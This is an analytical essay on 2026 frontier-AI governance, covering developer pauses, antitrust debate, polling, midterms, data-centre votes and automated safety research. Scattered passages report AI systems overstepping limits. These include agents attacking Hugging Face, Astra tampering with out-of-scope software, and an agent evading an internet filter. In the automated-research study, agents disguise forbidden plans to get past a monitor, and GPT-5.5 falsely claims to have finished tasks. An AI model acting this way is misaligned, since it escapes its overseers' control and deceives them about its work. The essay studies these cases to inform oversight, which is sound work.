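The British institute's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra show how useful this access can be. The institute examined the model before release, without the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block cyberattacks. In 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment by tampering with software they relied on. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The version on sale has the classifiers, so customers may never see this behaviour. But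 the public learned of the result on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model.

A developer can also decline to take part. A legal commentary on Mondaq reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to the British institute for testing, and says this was a first for a major model. The commentary gives no reason for the decision, which could have been as ordinary as a lack of time, but Britain has no power over the company comparable to the American government's. Earlier that summer, an export-control order had taken two of Anthropic's models offline, and the company had then promised the American government earlier access to its important new models.

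The same commentary describes two proposals to strengthen the British system. OpenAI has suggested that Britain adopt AI-specific rules centred on the institute, and a parliamentary committee wants to establish the institute in law. Neither proposal would guarantee access to models unless the new law also required developers to hand them over.

### The pauses of 2026

The companies restrained themselves most in the months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Much of the work they stopped was reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The tasks may involve using software or the internet, so a model can do damage before its release.

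| Made public | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk settings for reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools | Until it is confident in new safeguards |
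| September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date reported |

OpenAI described the first two measures in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic also halted outside evaluations of its models' cyberattack abilities. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, adds that OpenAI slowed its development work more broadly.

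The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) linked OpenAI's September pause to another escape, on 20 September, in which an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. Days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that OpenAI had dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

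Several of these measures were restraint in the strict sense because they stopped training, which Lutnick's order in June did not do. They also show that a developer can act within days, without a court case, on information that no regulator has.

The August pauses were short. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost the company more, since it gave up sales of a nearly finished product. But caution was also in OpenAI's commercial interest, because businesses don't want to buy an agent that ignores its instructions, and OpenAI could be liable for what such an agent did.

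The companies also decided for themselves when it was safe to resume. OpenAI did not publish a test that its new safeguards would have to pass. It is unclear whether the September pause had ended by early December, or whether OpenAI still intended to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Whether a pause would survive competition

A developer that is six months ahead of its nearest rival loses only about a thirteenth of its lead if it pauses for two weeks after an accident. A pause that lasts until someone solves a hard safety problem could use up the entire lead, and nothing that happened in 2026 tested whether a company would accept that.

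Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its safety measures. A new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment and relies more on published safety plans and risk reports. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

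The serious argument for this change is that careful companies would slow down and reckless ones would take the lead, an objection Katja Grace reported in 2022. Anthropic has not given up pauses altogether, since it paused some training in August.

But the condition means the promise doesn't apply when competition is close, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Suppose every developer adopted the same rule, and the leader was six months ahead and considered a three-month lead significant. Only the leader would pause, and it would resume after three months. If the two leading companies were level, neither would pause, however dangerous their models. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks a company cannot control, which made no exception for what rivals do.

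### Why companies ask for outside rules

A company that would slow down if its rivals did has a reason to want someone to restrain them all. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and that safety research was falling behind. He also cited the Hugging Face attack as evidence that existing safeguards were inadequate. Employees of AI companies have supported the same cause in the letter *Pacing the Frontier*.

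Amodei proposed three steps to slow development, not halt it. First, companies would give outside evaluators, from organisations such as METR, continuing access to their internal systems and training, much like the access employees have. The companies would then coordinate their pace with each other, and finally governments would cooperate across borders. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed only to the first step, and that Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

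Evaluators inside the companies could provide the knowledge that authorities lacked during the Hugging Face attack, but they would still depend on the companies for access. AI Central reports that the FTC also planned to demand information from METR. Evaluators may therefore have to consider whether their findings will reach an investigator, and companies may become warier of letting evaluators in.

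Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported Amodei's call. But Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). If Meta did not slow down, the other companies would face the same competitive pressure that Anthropic cited for weakening its own pledge.

Companies also have self-interested reasons to want rules. Duball reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its share offering, partly because it is unclear which laws apply when a chatbot causes harm. Clear standards would make those claims more predictable.

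### The dispute over antitrust law

Amodei's second step may be illegal. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a court could treat an agreed slowdown as a deal to produce less. The companies' safety motive might not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that barred its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that a defendant cannot justify such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

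The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the legal risk for some joint ventures, but the law firm Holland & Knight considers its protection only partial. Congress wrote the act mainly for companies that do research or production together, not for companies that agree to do less of either.

*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. FTC Chair Ferguson replied that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies were trying to keep challengers out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he also doubted the companies' sincerity.

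His suspicion makes most sense when applied to the two requests together. An agreement among the leaders to slow down would, by itself, help smaller rivals catch up. If regulation also slowed those rivals, or imposed costs that only large companies could afford, the leaders could keep their position while spending less on research. AI Central makes a similar complaint about the White House Accord, which anticipates that governments may turn its measures into law. If they did, the signatories would have helped write rules that suit the way they already work.

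A slowdown could still be necessary even if companies would benefit from it. Under a narrower antitrust exemption, the government could approve each agreement for a fixed period, and smaller developers could compete freely until they approached the frontier. Officials would have to decide whether each agreement served safety or profit, which would require good information about the companies' models.

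Other officials think safety work needs no exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, saying that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that antitrust law does not forbid legitimate cooperation on safety. Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy that reassures companies about sharing technical information on cyberattacks. But that policy does not settle whether companies may agree on how fast to develop AI or when to release it, as Amodei's second step requires.

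The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) records a debate, still unresolved in mid-November, over whether companies that agree to slow down for safety need special protection from antitrust law. A company can pause alone or admit outside evaluators without an exemption. Congress could also avoid the antitrust problem by ordering every developer to slow down, because companies that obey a law are not making an agreement with each other.

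## Public opinion, elections and local resistance to data centres

Congress would be more likely to order developers to slow down if voters demanded it. Americans tell pollsters that they distrust AI and want rules for it, and in November 2026 they elected many critics of the industry. But most voters care more about other issues, and they have used their power most directly against data centres near their homes.

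### What the polls find

Four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if development slows, according to Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He doesn't name the poll, but the figure matches the result of one that Gallup ran in spring 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank.

Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* both cite more recent figures, from NBC News' midterm exit poll. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) cites a survey by Heatmap, an energy news site.

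| Pollster | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | April–May 2025, about 3,100 adults | Should the government keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that means fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules, 9% go faster |
| Heatmap | August 2026, general public | Attitude to data-centre development in one's own community | 75% opposed |
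| NBC News | November 2026, midterm voters | Attitude to a new data centre in one's own community | 76% opposed |
| NBC News | November 2026, midterm voters | Will AI harm society more than it helps? | Two-thirds yes |
| NBC News | November 2026, midterm voters | How much did AI and data centres matter to your vote for Congress? | 23% "crucial", 33% "major" |

Wiblin also reports that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, but he gives no pollster, date or question wording, so the figures deserve less weight.

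Gallup's question is a fairly demanding test of support because it mentions a downside, slower development. But that downside is abstract, and a question that mentioned falling behind China might produce a smaller majority. The poll also predates the attacks by AI agents in the summer of 2026, so it doesn't measure the public's reaction to them.

Small changes in wording can considerably affect poll results on pausing AI development. In spring 2023, YouGov found that 58–61% of Americans supported a pause on some AI development, depending on how it framed the question. The research group Rethink Priorities included a neutral option, which about a fifth of people chose, and found 51% support. Many people who tell pollsters they support a pause have probably never thought about one before.

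NBC's question about voting has a different problem because it covered "AI and data centers" together, as The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* notes. A voter angry about an electricity bill and a voter afraid of human extinction would both have called the issue crucial, although they want very different things from Congress.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. But the polling firm SSRS interviewed tens of thousands of voters for several news organisations at once, according to NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026), so similar figures from different broadcasters may come from the same interviews.

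### Why a popular policy can be a low priority

A voter can call AI, prices, immigration and corruption all major factors, so more than half of voters can say this about AI even if hardly any of them put it first. AI does worse when pollsters ask people to rank issues. A Marquette poll in Wisconsin found strong opposition to data centres, but voters ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. Wiblin, who would like AI to have mattered more, guesses that it was the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash against Republicans.

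Politicians respond mainly to the voters they could lose. Suppose 240,000 of a district's 300,000 voters favour strict AI rules, but only 3,000 would switch parties over that issue, compared with 30,000 over prices. A representative could safely oppose the rules unless the race was very close.

AI rules also lack a party that champions them. Republicans and Democrats dislike AI about equally, so neither party gains an obvious advantage by taking up the issue. This makes a bipartisan law more plausible, but it also means that a Republican voter who wants AI rules usually has several other reasons to keep voting Republican.

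### What the midterms decided

Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats, the largest House majority they have won since 1990, according to ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). Republicans had at least 173 House seats, and three races were still undecided in late November. Lower Democratic totals, such as the 256 House seats in WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), come from earlier counts.

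AI contributed to this result but probably did not decide it. Exit polls suggest that the elections were more a referendum on President Trump than on AI, although an investment analyst told Reuters that they looked like the opposite. CBS News (2026) found that frustration with the economy drove the vote, and that most voters disapproved of Trump's tariffs and of military action against Iran. Opposition to data centres did not divide voters neatly by party, because most Republicans shared it and still voted Republican.

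AI played a bigger role in individual races. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised to halt new data centres and defeated Governor Greg Abbott. But Democrats won almost everywhere that year, so nobody can say how either candidate would have done without the issue.

### What the industry's money bought

Two networks of political groups together spent more than $110 million on AI policy. Leading the Future, which venture capitalists and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman helped to fund, wants light federal rules. Public First wants stricter ones, but it too took money from a leader of a frontier developer, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei.

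| Network | Spending | Candidates who won |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |
| Public First | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |

These success rates don't show which network was more persuasive, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives an example from the cryptocurrency industry, whose main group, Fairshake, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

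The AI networks spent the most on a Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, who wrote the state's RAISE Act, lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent only $8 million opposing him. The defeat could still frighten other legislators, but OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million.

After the primaries, the networks became more cautious. In late October, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The candidates they backed also did not always side with them on AI policy. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's next governor, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed.

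Elon Musk spent at least $445 million, far more than both networks combined, but mostly to help Republicans in general. About $224 million of it went to Texas, where his preferred candidates for governor and senator lost.

Political spending may be more effective after an election than before it. Blocking a bill is easier than passing one, as Leading the Future's spokesman hinted after the election when he reminded campaigners of the Senate's 60-vote rule.

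### What the winners have promised

The new Congress will include several people with detailed plans for frontier AI. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's transparency law, wants federal safety standards with independent verification. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan wants to ban both superintelligence and AI systems that design more capable successors, according to Crowell & Moring. House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions.

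Democratic leaders have been vaguer. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one to protect their powers, Lau and colleagues report. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. The party's plan for its first 100 days focuses on living costs, health care and investigations of the administration, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026).

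Investigations are the easiest promise for Democrats to keep because they don't need the president's signature. Investigators could compel companies to disclose what they are training and how their tests went, which would give outside authorities some of the information they lack, but they couldn't stop any of the training.

State officials may act sooner. Democrats took five attorney general's offices from Republicans. The incoming attorney general of Texas has promised a 30-day review of gaps in the state's consumer, competition and employment laws, and the incoming attorney general of Michigan has promised rules on AI misuse in his first 100 days. Their stated targets are mostly unfair pricing and deceptive marketing, not the training of frontier models.

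### Local votes on data centres

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose stricter limits in 40, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects. Other counts of local measures are higher, partly because some include votes held earlier in the year.

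Many of the measures cap a site's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts. Others impose a pause of 180 days or require a public vote on each project. One Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. In Sunbury, an Ohio city of fewer than 9,000 people, a 25-megawatt cap blocked a $2 billion Amazon project.

Residents can use this power without waiting for a national politician. In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, campaigners needed only 212 valid signatures to put a cap on the ballot, according to Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*. The campaign group Data Center Resistance claims that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1 nationwide but lost almost everywhere.

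Voters mostly wanted to protect their electricity bills, water and surroundings. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, argues that a town rejecting a large server site is deciding about permits and costs, not about AI research. The first response in Congress fits that reading. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from costs that data centres create. The bill could pass and satisfy many of these voters without affecting AI training runs.

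### The pause in Texas

In August 2026 Governor Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the state's main electricity grid, and paused new connections until the audit was finished. The requests came to 474 gigawatts, according to *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026). That is about five times the highest demand the grid has ever met, and regulators expect that much of the requested demand will never materialise.

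On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres until the audit was complete. Campaigners soon found that the agency's automated system was still approving some permits, and the agency shut it down. Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* describes how the agency resumed normal reviews in mid-November, after Abbott had lost the election. The grid operator did not plan to report its findings until 10 December. The first permit after the pause apparently went to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project.

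The pause did not stop construction that was already under way. Kern (2026) reports in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase* that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene by 10 September. Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around 1 November, in the middle of the pause. Developers can also avoid a grid pause by building their own power plants.

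Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027 and has promised a moratorium until the legislature passes stricter laws, which could take until its session ends in May. She has suggested it would cover only new permits. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* cites estimates of 25 gigawatts already under construction in Texas, another 4.6 with permits and about 90 at an early stage. A moratorium on new permits would therefore affect about three-quarters of this capacity, but not the capacity that developers will use first.

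### Whether local limits slow frontier training

A 25-megawatt cap is low enough to keep a frontier training site out of a town. If an H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, 25 megawatts can run about 18,000 chips. A cluster of 100,000 would need about 140 megawatts. The six Abilene buildings together have 618 megawatts, more than four times what that cluster would need.

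A developer needs only a few large sites and can look for them anywhere, so towns that refuse a data centre may only send it to another town. Analysts expect projects to move to other states, and some could move abroad, where American regulators would find it harder to inspect them. Texas's decisions matter much more than any town's because the state accounts for roughly a quarter of the American data-centre capacity due by 2030.

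Local limits also take effect slowly. Amazon did not plan to start building in Sunbury until 2028, so blocking that project cannot affect any model trained before then. Many state laws protect projects that already have approval. If the most dangerous training happens in the next two years, it will mostly use data centres that new votes cannot block.

The clearest early effect of local limits is on cost. When new data centres are hard to build, the owners of existing ones can charge higher rents. The largest developers can afford those rents better than universities or start-ups can, so local limits might strengthen the companies that worry people most. A developer short of capacity would also have to choose between training new models and serving customers, and it might well protect its training and raise its prices.

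The growth of American computing power could eventually slow if many towns refused data centres at once, Texas imposed a long moratorium, and other large states adopted similar policies. Investors sold shares in several data-centre companies after the election, partly because of this possibility and partly in reaction to a new Congress. Even if growth slowed, a local authority could decide only whether a data centre is built, because it has no practical way to control what a company computes inside.

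### Waiting for a warning shot

Since current opinion has not produced a law, some campaigners expect that a serious accident will. Wiblin's plan for the new Congress combines this theory with steps that legislators could take immediately. He thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate, but not enough to override a veto unless it were too weak to help much. He suggests four ways to make progress in the meantime:

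1. Pass measures that already have wide support in both parties, such as protecting model weights from Chinese theft and tightening chip controls.
2. Put funding for the government's AI testing centre into bills that a president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill.
3. Question and, if necessary, reject nominees for government jobs that involve AI.
4. Hold hearings and make company staff answer under oath about their models, computing power and unpublished safety tests.

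Wiblin doesn't think these steps are enough. He wants to slow development while models are around human level, so that companies have time to check whether the models are safe. He guesses that changing Trump's mind, or winning enough votes to override him, will take another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack. It might be an AI visibly seeking power, an attack that disables essential services or, at worst, a pandemic caused by an AI.

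He expects the politics to change abruptly after such an event. Legislators now try to improve safety with as little disruption to companies as possible, but an angry public might see that disruption as a benefit. Many more politicians would get involved, most of whom would know little about AI. They would need a simple message, which he thinks will be "ban superintelligence". He wants experts to draft good laws now because nobody will have time to think carefully later.

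### What followed the summer's incidents

The Hugging Face attack in July was a partial test of the theory. Within about three months, members of Congress introduced several bills, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed an investigation, and six companies signed a voluntary accord. Nearly five months after the attack, Congress still had not passed a law that would let anyone stop a model.

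Public concern grew through the year, and the November election helped sustain it. On 30 November Amodei published an outline for legislation and announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The attack raised interest in AI safety for months, but legislators who already had reasons to oppose binding rules mostly kept opposing them.

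Wiblin can reply that the attack was too small, since it hurt few ordinary people. That may be right, but it makes his theory hard to refute, because anyone can say after a failure that the shock wasn't big enough. A fairer test would set the conditions beforehand. For example, if an AI system disabled a hospital network and Congress still passed nothing binding within six months, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

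Older disasters led to federal legislation in some cases but not in others. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide poisoned more than 100 Americans, and the following June Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe. Reformers had been promoting a bill since 1933, so they had a text ready. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School. About 90% of Americans at the time supported background checks on all gun buyers, but four months after the shooting a bill to extend the checks got only 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed.

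The scandal over Nvidia's chief executive supports Wiblin's advice about preparation. When the scandal broke on 29 October, legislators had already drafted chip controls and found a bill to attach them to. But the legislators' main motive was rivalry with China, and fear of AI itself might not prompt Congress to act as readily.

### A hasty or misdirected response

A shock can also produce a bad law. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the government later used one section of the act to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress did not end that programme until 2015.

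Critics already see a similar danger in the bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence, under which violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a federal AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. A frightened Congress might also pass such a bill without settling whether it covers AI already in use. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) raises this problem.

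Public anger could also fall on data centres because they are the easiest target. After an AI-caused blackout, a state could halt data-centre permits within a day, as Texas nearly did, while the developer kept training in finished buildings. Because officials would appear to have acted, the pressure on them might ease before anyone had dealt with the model that caused the blackout.

Preparation reduces these risks, but companies can prepare too. Amodei's outline would require risk assessments before training and let the government block unsafe models. It might also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. But he rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". If legislators suddenly needed a text, they might choose his, and the law's strictness would then depend partly on what a frontier developer had been willing to propose.

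## Relying on outside intervention compared with direct work

Nobody knows yet whether Congress, a court or a summit will restrain frontier developers, so people who fear AI have to decide what to do in the meantime. Some wait for an authority to act, some campaign, draft bills or sue to make one act, and some do direct work, meaning technical research or institution-building that helps whether or not an authority acts. Campaigners also need governments to act, but they try to make that more likely, so only the people who wait are relying passively on outside intervention.

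People can move from one approach to another. The computer scientist David Krueger spent six months helping to set up Britain's AI Safety Institute and left in early 2024. Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that Krueger has since called many of the institute's methods "silly". Krueger's new organisation, Evitable, campaigns for enforceable international limits on AI capabilities.

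An authority can also do direct work. For example, UK AISI drafts sample arguments that developers could use to show that a model is safe.

### A simple model of the choice

Let *a* be the chance of an AI catastrophe if no authority intervenes effectively, and *b* the smaller chance if one does. Let *p* be the chance of effective intervention, and *d* the fraction of the risk that direct work removes in either case. Then:

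total risk = (1 − *d*)[(1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*]

Suppose, purely for illustration, that *a* is 20%, *b* is 8%, *p* is 30% and *d* is 10%. The part in square brackets comes to 16.4%, and direct work lowers it to 14.8%. Raising *p* by ten points removes 1.1 points of risk, while raising *d* by ten points removes 1.6. Direct work does better here because it reduces risk whether or not anyone intervenes, and because considerable risk remains even after intervention.

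Other assumptions can reverse the order or widen the gap:

| Assumptions | Risk removed by ten more points of *p* | Risk removed by ten more points of *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 1.1 points | 1.6 points |
| Intervention works better (*b* is 2%) | 1.6 points | 1.5 points |
| Intervention is already likely (*p* is 80%) | 1.1 points | 1.0 points |
| Direct work already removes half the risk (*d* is 50%) | 0.6 points | 1.6 points |

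A point of *p* is worth more than a point of *d* only if *s*(1 + *p* − *d*) is greater than 1, where *s* is the share of the risk that intervention removes. With the starting numbers, *s* is 60% and the expression equals 0.72.

But raising *p* by a point may take more or less time or money than raising *d* by a point. With the starting numbers, campaigning is better if it would raise *p* by more than about 1.5 times as many points as the same effort would add to *d*. Nobody can measure either effect well. The value of *p* itself is just as uncertain, since the earlier arithmetic on joint conditions gave anything from 17% to 70%. As *p* rises across that range, total risk falls from 16.2% to 10.4%.

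Waiting for outside intervention doesn't change *p* or *d*. Confidence that governments will act doesn't justify waiting, because even if intervention were certain, total risk would be 7.2%, and raising *d* by ten points would still cut it by 0.8 points. Waiting makes sense only for people who expect intervention to remove nearly all the danger, or who have nothing useful to contribute.

### How direct work helps authorities, and restraint helps research

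The model treats *p* and *d* as independent, but authorities need tools that direct work produces. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) cites a taxonomy of technical work on AI governance with six parts: assessing systems, giving outsiders access, verifying claims, securing models, turning goals into workable rules, and monitoring the wider field. Work in several of these areas would give officials the knowledge they lacked in 2026.

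An authority with legal power but no technical standard can do little except refuse. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House staff member, argues that the officials who restricted Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June did not know what safety standard would satisfy them. The government's testing centre could not help much because its staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis. Officials let Fable 5 return after Anthropic built a better classifier, which is an example of direct work.

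Governments can usefully set a cautious limit on AI development before researchers have solved the main safety problems, because recognising that a system might be unsafe is easier than making it safe. Some people disagree because they expect a law written without a clear standard to put arbitrary obstacles in front of the people working on those problems.

In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed phasing in mandatory testing of AI models, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. At first, a standards body funded by the developers and backed by Washington would test models that companies submitted voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could sell it in the United States. Hassabis did not explain how the body would make Chinese developers take part.

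Suppose a new evaluation method raises *d* by one point because developers use it to fix their models, and raises *p* by one point because regulators use it to justify an order. It would reduce risk by about 0.27 points, compared with 0.16 from raising *d* alone by one point.

Restraint can in turn help research by giving researchers time to finish their work. Suppose direct work still removes 10% of the risk without intervention but 50% with it. Raising *p* by ten points then removes 1.4 points of risk instead of 1.1. It would reduce risk more than raising *d* by ten points only if the extra time let researchers remove more than 80% of the risk that remained.

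Authorities can also use what developers admit about the dangers of AI. In late September Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt development of ChatGPT until third parties approved its safeguards. The filing, which the blogger Zvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, relied on OpenAI's own statements about existential risk and said the companies had asked the government to "tie them to the mast". Other developers may respond by publishing less about what worries them.

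### Automated safety research

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) provides some of the best recent evidence that direct work can progress quickly. The project, carried out largely at Anthropic, tested whether AI agents could find ways to train bad behaviour out of other models. It covered ten kinds of failure, including deception, power seeking, flattering agreement with users and compliance with jailbreaks.

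For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, chose a method and described it in a short paper. A separate AI monitor then checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying a stronger model's answers. The agent had about 30 minutes on one chip to train a small open-weight model, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could see each other's scores and build on the best methods.

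Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five public tests of the same failure. For each test, they measured the share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result that the method had closed, then took the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, while one that closed 30% on all three would score 30%. The geometric mean therefore favoured methods that changed the behaviour in general. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

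The leading method for each of the ten failures also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. The difference in cost is still large. An agent used about $4 of computing an hour for its own reasoning, while a researcher earned $150 an hour.

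In a smaller experiment that was closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full safety training. Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the score on that same audit, so the comparison probably overstates how well its method works.

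The agents also cheated, and the monitors caught 39 cases among 1,601 methods (2.4%). Most were attempts to resubmit an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, but in eight cases an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. The count includes only cheating the monitors noticed, and these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

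The study covers failures that someone already knows how to measure. A dangerous failure might appear only after an agent has worked for days, or be too rare for anyone to have built a test for it. Chen and colleagues expect such problems to take longer to fix, and they worry that safety will improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. If they are right, progress on the easy failures gives researchers a reason to want more time to work on the hard ones.

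### How automated research could mislead

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British institute explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) how automated research could go badly wrong even if no agent tried to sabotage it. They note that nobody can safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge what the results imply about real use. People are often bad at that judgement, so training an agent to satisfy human reviewers can teach it to make the mistakes that reviewers miss.

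Evidence from several tests is also hard to combine, because the tests may share blind spots. Suppose three safety tests would each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. All three would miss it only 0.8% of the time if their errors were independent, but up to 20% of the time if they shared a blind spot. Agents that run on the same model are more likely to share blind spots than a varied group of people, so a thousand experiments by such agents may provide much less evidence than they seem to.

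In the risk model, such errors could make *d* negative. A developer that would have held back a model for lack of evidence might release it because of a long, convincing report that was wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen, but they don't estimate how likely it is. They cite an OpenAI result showing that current models already misreport their work. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples.

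### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the idea to older safety-critical industries. After the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform explosion killed 167 people, for example, Britain required offshore operators to have a safety case accepted by the regulator before they could operate.

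This rule puts the burden of proof on the company, whereas officials bore it in the American drilling moratorium case. A regulator that receives safety cases can refuse permission if the company's argument is poor, without proving that an accident will happen.

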